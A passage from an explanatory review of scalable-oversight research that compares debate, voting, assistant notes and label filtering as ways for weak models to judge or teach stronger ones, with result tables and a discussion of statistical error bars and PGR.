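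The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompt without a debate let the teacher explain itself, while the debate prompt allowed only one word. Writing out an explanation may have helped it reach the right verdict. But the prompt for background notes also asked for "Yes" or "No", and the teacher improved there, so the short reply can't be the whole problem.

Sang and colleagues proposed two explanations. One was that the models were too weak, because the debaters had limited ability to follow instructions and the 1.8-billion-parameter teacher could not handle their long, conflicting arguments. The other was that debate suits subjective reasoning and may not suit a task like SciQ, which has objective answers.

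### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested much more capable models on two tasks with objective answers: competitive programming, where a program has to pass hidden tests, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from example grids. A proposer writes and defends a solution, a critic (another copy of the same model) agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

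Debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings, compared with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed. One of these gains shrank to 7 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairings.

The unaided teacher in the SciQ experiment had no one defending the answer, so a closer comparison is between a judge that sees only the solution and one that also sees a single critique. The table shows how much the critique added, and how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict:

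| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from one critique (points) | Judge checked: without → with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +18.5 | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | 98% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | −1.6 | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | +2.3 | 61% → 25% |

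In the three successful pairings, rebuttals after the critique hardly ever changed the verdict. The figures for checking are less certain than the scores because they come from Claude Opus's ratings of sampled transcripts, and no human confirmed those ratings.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when two conditions are met. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions were met in the three pairings where debate helped and neither was met in the other two, so we can't tell from these results which condition matters more.

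A further test does support the idea that the critic's advantage matters. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's score without a critique rose from 0.661 to 0.801, but the score with one stayed at about 0.85. The stronger judge achieved most of the gain on its own that the weaker judge had needed the critique to reach.

One failure resembles the hydrogen case. The critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge dismissed the objection by citing a special rule for zero that wasn't in the program, and it approved the solution with 99% confidence.

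### Weak judges and assigned sides

These results suggest that debate can suit questions with objective answers. Its usefulness may depend more on whether the judge can check what it reads. A judge can trace a program step by step or compare a proposed rule with the example grids, but a small model that is uncertain about what organic chemistry studies has no similar way to test a claim about it.

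Even so, debate can work on factual questions. When Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over their pairs of statements, human accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. But the three small open models they tried as judges, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, all became less accurate, though only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72% to 48%, was statistically significant. Since the debaters were strong, a weak judge seems to be enough to make debate fail. Judging ability may not be the only factor, because Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse by 6 points, though that may have been chance.

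Weak judges may handle conflicting arguments poorly. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step than when the advisers debated. Stronger judges did about 3% to 4% better with debate. All this supports Sang and colleagues' first explanation, especially the part about the teacher.

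Their debate also differed from that of Elasky and colleagues in who chose the sides. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose whether to agree or disagree, so a judge could improve by adopting a good critic's verdict without understanding the argument. In the 2024 experiment, one debater always defended the answer and the other always attacked it, so the teacher could learn nothing from their positions and had to work out which argument was better.

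The judges do seem to have relied on the critic's verdict. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues reported that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which accounts for some of the drop, but the researchers still suspected the judges were often "rubber stamping". The high rates of checking in the table don't contradict this, because they cover only correct verdicts.

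The update also added mathematics problems, and debate now beat the unopposed proposer in five of eight pairings. In one of the new gains, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.727 with a critique, below the 0.750 it scored when it saw only the solution. A commenter objected that a critic free to agree is closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format was not adversarial, and their paper cautions that its conditions do not transfer directly to debates with assigned sides. Earlier evidence on debate was also mixed. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate had no consistent advantage over direct answering on tasks where the debaters had no information hidden from the judge.

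The assigned sides may explain why the same two Qwen models did well with background notes and badly with debate. Qwen-7B-base was much better than the teacher at recognising correct answers, scoring 0.819 with five examples, and could pass this knowledge on in its notes. In the debate, one copy had to argue for the wrong verdict on every question, so half of what the teacher read was misleading. However, assigned sides worked on SciQ in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), which used larger teachers trained to read the debates.

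## Combining assistance with voting, and what the measurements can show

Voting and background notes from the stronger model had each made the weak teacher more accurate, so Sang and colleagues combined them. They tried two ways of getting several votes from one assisted teacher without further training.

One way was to take votes from different layers. A language model turns the output of its last layer into words with a final matrix. Sang and colleagues applied the same matrix to the two layers before the last, which gave three verdicts on each question. Earlier layers could not produce coherent answers. The last layer scored 0.749, the other two scored 0.683 and 0.690, and the majority vote scored 0.717, which is worse than the last layer alone. In an equal vote, the two weaker layers can outvote the best one. But three voters with these accuracies and independent errors would have reached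 0.79, so the layers must have shared many of their mistakes.

The other way was to repeat the assisted labelling 11 times and take the majority verdict. The runs differ because the models pick each word at random from the most likely candidates. Voting raised the teacher's accuracy from 0.749 to 0.768 and the student's from 0.848 to 0.851. These are the paper's highest teacher and student scores.

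Eleven voters with independent errors would have reached an accuracy of about 0.97. Runs of the same model fall far short of that because voting mostly makes the model's answers more consistent. Suppose the teacher labels one question correctly in 80% of runs and another in 30%. A vote of 11 runs gets the first question right 99% of the time and the second only 8% of the time. As runs are added, the vote's accuracy levels off at the share of questions that the teacher gets right more often than not. The measured accuracy leveled off at about 0.77. Sang and colleagues blamed the limited variation between runs and suggested using models of similar size but different architectures.

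### Weak labels in the prompt

The notes made almost no difference when the student learned from five labelled examples in its prompt instead of through finetuning (0.819 without notes, 0.821 with them). A large change was unlikely, because with five labels per prompt, the teacher's 7.3-point improvement adds only about one correct label for every three prompts.

Accuracy was higher when the prompt showed a confidence score beside each label, reaching 0.836 with the unaided teacher's labels and 0.843 with the assisted teacher's. Sang and colleagues credited the scores with an improvement of about 2 points. However, only the prompt with scores included a warning that the example labels might contain errors, so either the scores or the warning could have helped.

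The choice of examples made a similarly small difference. Random examples gave 0.819, compared with 0.827 for the examples closest in meaning to the new question, 0.822 for those with the most words in common with it, and 0.813 for a method that favours varied examples. Sang and colleagues pointed out that similarity is hard to judge on complex tasks such as large coding projects, and proposed that a strong auxiliary model could do this.

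### How much of this is noise?

The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of the teacher and of the students, in percentage points. The baseline is the single or unaided teacher in the same experiment.

| Method | Teacher | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 17 GPT-2-small models, bootstrap | +2.8 | medium +1.9, large +1.2, XL 0.0 |
| 7 GPT-2-medium models, bootstrap | +2.0 | large +1.0, XL +0.8 |
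| 13 layers of GPT-2-medium | +2.5 | large +0.4, XL +0.1 |
| AdaBoost | +0.1 | medium −0.1, large −0.5, XL −0.9 |
| Gradient boosting | +1.0 | medium 0.0, large +0.8, XL −0.6 |
| Debate, round 3 | −0.9 | Qwen-7B −0.4 |
| Background notes | +7.3 | Qwen-7B +2.2 |
| Notes and 11-run vote | +9.2 | Qwen-7B +2.5 |
| Notes, five labels in the prompt | +7.3 | Qwen-7B +0.2 |
| Notes, five labels with confidence scores | +7.3 | Qwen-7B +0.7 |

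Most of the student changes are small enough to be luck in the choice of test questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and calculating how far a score would vary from draw to draw. For two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

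Sang and colleagues give the size of the test set, 2,000 pairs, only for the ensemble experiments. If the Qwen experiments used the same number, the difference between two accuracies near 0.85 has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. The student's 0.3-point gain from the 11-run vote is about a quarter of its standard error, so it is no evidence of an improvement. The 2.2-point gain from the notes is borderline, at 1.9 times its standard error. The teacher's gain of 7.3 points is about five times its standard error and is almost certainly real.

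This formula assumes the two scores came from separate sets of questions, but both models answered the same ones. Two models usually get many of the same questions wrong, so some of the random error cancels out when their scores are compared. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question. If the two students' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 0.008 and the gain from the notes would be clearly significant. The extra 0.3 points would not be significant even at a correlation of 0.9. Sang and colleagues published only total accuracies, so readers cannot make this comparison from the paper.

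The 2,000 pairs are not independent either, because each question appears twice, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. If a student that knows the topic tends to get both pairs right, the true standard error could be up to 1.4 times what the formula gives. But a student that accepts answers too readily will tend to get one pair right and the other wrong, which makes the standard error smaller.

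None of these corrections accounts for chance variation in training. A model finetuned twice on the same data, with a different random starting point or order of examples, will usually get different scores. Sang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, but the gap between their two baselines for a single GPT-2-small teacher, 0.661 for bagging and 0.685 for boosting, may indicate how large this variation is. They describe the setup as the same, so the gap could come from chance or from an unreported difference.

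The bagging result depends heavily on which baseline is used. Seventeen GPT-2-small models voting together scored 0.689, which is 2.8 points above the first baseline but only 0.4 above the second. Measured against the students in the boosting experiment, the three students of the pooled teacher would show changes of +0.6, +0.8 and −0.3 points, instead of +1.9, +1.2 and 0. The evidence that bagging helps students is therefore weak. None of the seven students in the bagging experiments got worse, which is somewhat reassuring, but several of those comparisons share a baseline, so one baseline run that scored low by chance could have inflated several gains.

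Repeating the experiments with several random seeds would resolve much of this uncertainty. As of April 2024, Sang and colleagues had posted their dataset on GitHub but not their code, which they said they would release "after organization".

### The missing strong ceiling

Sang and colleagues did not train a strong ceiling model, so PGR cannot be calculated and the gain of 2.5 points is hard to judge. It would be most of the possible improvement if the ceiling were 0.86, but only a small part if it were 0.95.

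Lang and colleagues finetuned a Qwen-7B model on correct SciQ labels, and its score of 90.0% can serve as a rough ceiling. Given that ceiling, PGR is 0.67 with the unaided teacher, 0.66 with the notes, and 0.63 with the notes and the vote. PGR fell although the student improved, because the teacher improved more. These PGR values are approximate because Lang and colleagues used a different sample of SciQ and about twice as many training examples.

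A falling PGR doesn't mean the methods failed. If the aim is a good student, its accuracy matters most, and PGR is more useful for comparing ways of training on the same labels. Li and Cai similarly distinguish between a student that beats its pooled teacher, one that beats the best single teacher, and one that matches a student trained on correct labels. They prove that, for linear students, meeting one of these benchmarks doesn't imply meeting another.

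### Teachers trained on debates

Lang and colleagues combined debate, voting and weak-to-strong training more successfully. Their debaters were two copies of Qwen-14B, the model they also used as the student. For each SciQ pair, one copy argued for its assigned verdict, the other argued for the opposite verdict and listed flaws in the first argument, and the first then replied. The main difference from the 2024 experiment is that the teachers, four Qwen-7B models, learned how to use the debates. Lang and colleagues finetuned them on correct labels with a debate transcript attached to every example, using a separate set of debates for each model. They then averaged the four teachers' predictions to make the student's training labels.

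The student reached 92.6%, compared with 91.5% for a student trained on the labels of one Qwen-7B model without debate. The unaided teacher scored 90.0% and the strong ceiling was 93.4%, so the PGR was

$$\frac{92.6-90.0}{93.4-90.0}=\frac{2.6}{3.4}=76.5\%$$

Plain finetuning had a PGR of 1.5/3.4, or 44.1%. A 1.1-point difference in accuracy becomes a 32-point difference in PGR because the gap between teacher and ceiling is only 3.4 points. On 2,000 test pairs, 1.1 points would be about 1.3 standard errors in an unpaired comparison.

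The magnification is even greater on AnthropicHH, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. The teacher scored 48.8%, the student 50.2% and the strong ceiling 50.8%, which gives a PGR of 70%. But guessing scores 50% on this task, so even the model trained on correct labels learned almost nothing. The method also beat plain finetuning on all four datasets, which is better evidence for it, though the margins were only 0.6 to 1.1 points.

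Lang and colleagues also calculated PGR in an unusual way, measuring the gap from the unaided teacher even though the improved teachers supplied the labels. By the same method, the approximate PGR for Sang and colleagues would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 with the notes and 0.78 with the vote, instead of falling. Lang and colleagues don't report how accurate the pooled teachers were, so readers can't calculate the usual PGR or tell how much of the teachers' improvement reached the student.

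They did test which parts of the method mattered:

| Source of the SciQ labels | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| One teacher, no debate | 91.5% |
| One teacher trained with debates | 91.7% |
| Four teachers, same debates, different training seeds | 91.8% |
| Four teachers, different debates | 92.6% |

Most of the gain appeared when the teachers voting together had each read different debates. Debate alone made little difference, and so did a vote among teachers that had read the same debates. The same pattern held on the other three datasets. Lang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the arguments mattered most. This fits the earlier results on voting, since teachers that read different arguments are more likely to make different mistakes.

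Opposing arguments also worked better than one-sided ones. The student scored 91.5%, the same as with plain finetuning, when a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen verdict, and 91.6% when the adviser always argued against the teacher's initial verdict. However, Lang and colleagues never pooled four teachers trained without debate, so voting alone might account for part of the gain.

Lang and colleagues presented their April 2025 AAAI paper as the first to combine scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization in a simple way. Sang and colleagues had posted a paper combining the two in February 2024, which Lang and colleagues don't cite. Jeon and colleagues do cite Sang and colleagues' paper, but describe it as using debates among models to enhance strong models. Debate was the only form of assistance in Sang and colleagues' paper that made the student slightly worse.

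### Debate compared with plain voting

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made the kind of comparison that is missing here, though in a different setting. It tested 23 open models, most of them small, on arithmetic, word problems, general knowledge and common sense. In the debate condition, three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own, for three rounds in all, and then voted. In the voting condition, the model answered the question nine times independently, and the majority answer won. Both conditions therefore used nine answers per question.

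On average, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Debate and voting were about equal on three of the tasks, and voting was 2.3 points better on common sense. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens because the models had to keep rereading one another's answers. In this study, the benefit of debate came from having several answers to choose from, and discussing them did not improve accuracy.

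Long debates also created a measurement problem. In some runs the transcripts filled the space available for text, so the models returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. This made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting in one comparison, but the difference disappeared when Ferreira and colleagues gave the models more space.

They also tested the remedy that Sang and colleagues had suggested, mixing different kinds of models. On knowledge tasks, groups of weak and middling models sometimes beat their best member by 10 points or more. But voting produced this gain better than debate did, scoring 89.4% to debate's 88.4% across 80 groups of three different models. A group's accuracy depended mainly on how capable its members were, not on how much they differed.

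These results don't show that debate is useless for scalable oversight, because the models debated as equals and then voted, with no weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a different method from debate before a judge, where the debaters know more than the judge and may be able to pass on some of that knowledge. The need for a fair comparison still applies, so a method that uses several debates and several teachers should be compared with a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

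### Selecting labels

Voting and assistance are both meant to correct the teacher's labels, but another option is to discard the doubtful ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose filter had improved a chain of chess models, also applied it to SciQ and four other sets of multiple-choice questions. This time they trained the filter on a separate collection of exam questions with known answers, and trained the student only on the labels that the filter rated most trustworthy.

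The teacher was Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 71.3% on SciQ. The filter was remarkably good at finding its correct answers, and 98% of the labels it kept were right. The effect on a Qwen3-8B student was modest:

| Training for the student | SciQ accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.0% |
| Random selection of weak labels | 93.0% |
| Labels on which two weak teachers agreed | 93.2% |
| Labels kept by the filter | 93.8% |
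| Correct labels | 94.6% |

Almost perfect labels improved the student by only 0.8 points over a random selection, and entirely correct labels improved it by 1.6 points. A newer model can already answer most SciQ questions, so it has little to gain from a better teacher. The older Qwen-7B had more room to improve, but the same limit probably explains in part why the gains in 2024 were small. Filtering also favours easier questions, so the student may learn less from the remaining labels than their accuracy suggests.

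The same figures show that PGR can be high even when a student has learned nothing from its teacher. Before any training, the student already scored 91.0%, which is 85% of the way from the teacher's accuracy to the ceiling, or a PGR of 0.85. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's accuracy. By this measure, the filter recovered 78% of the improvement that correct labels would bring, compared with 56% for random selection.

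Selecting by agreement between two teachers was less reliable than the filter. Averaged over all five question sets, it raised the largest student's accuracy in one model family from 74.7% with random selection to 76.7%, but lowered it in the other family from 86.0% to 85.1%. The filter reached 80.9% and 87.1% for the same two students.

Unlike a simple vote, the filter needs known answers to learn from. In the main experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used the answer key to decide how many labels to keep, but not which ones. The filter worked only on tasks in the same format as its training data. When they trained it on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, it ranked a correct label above an incorrect one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.
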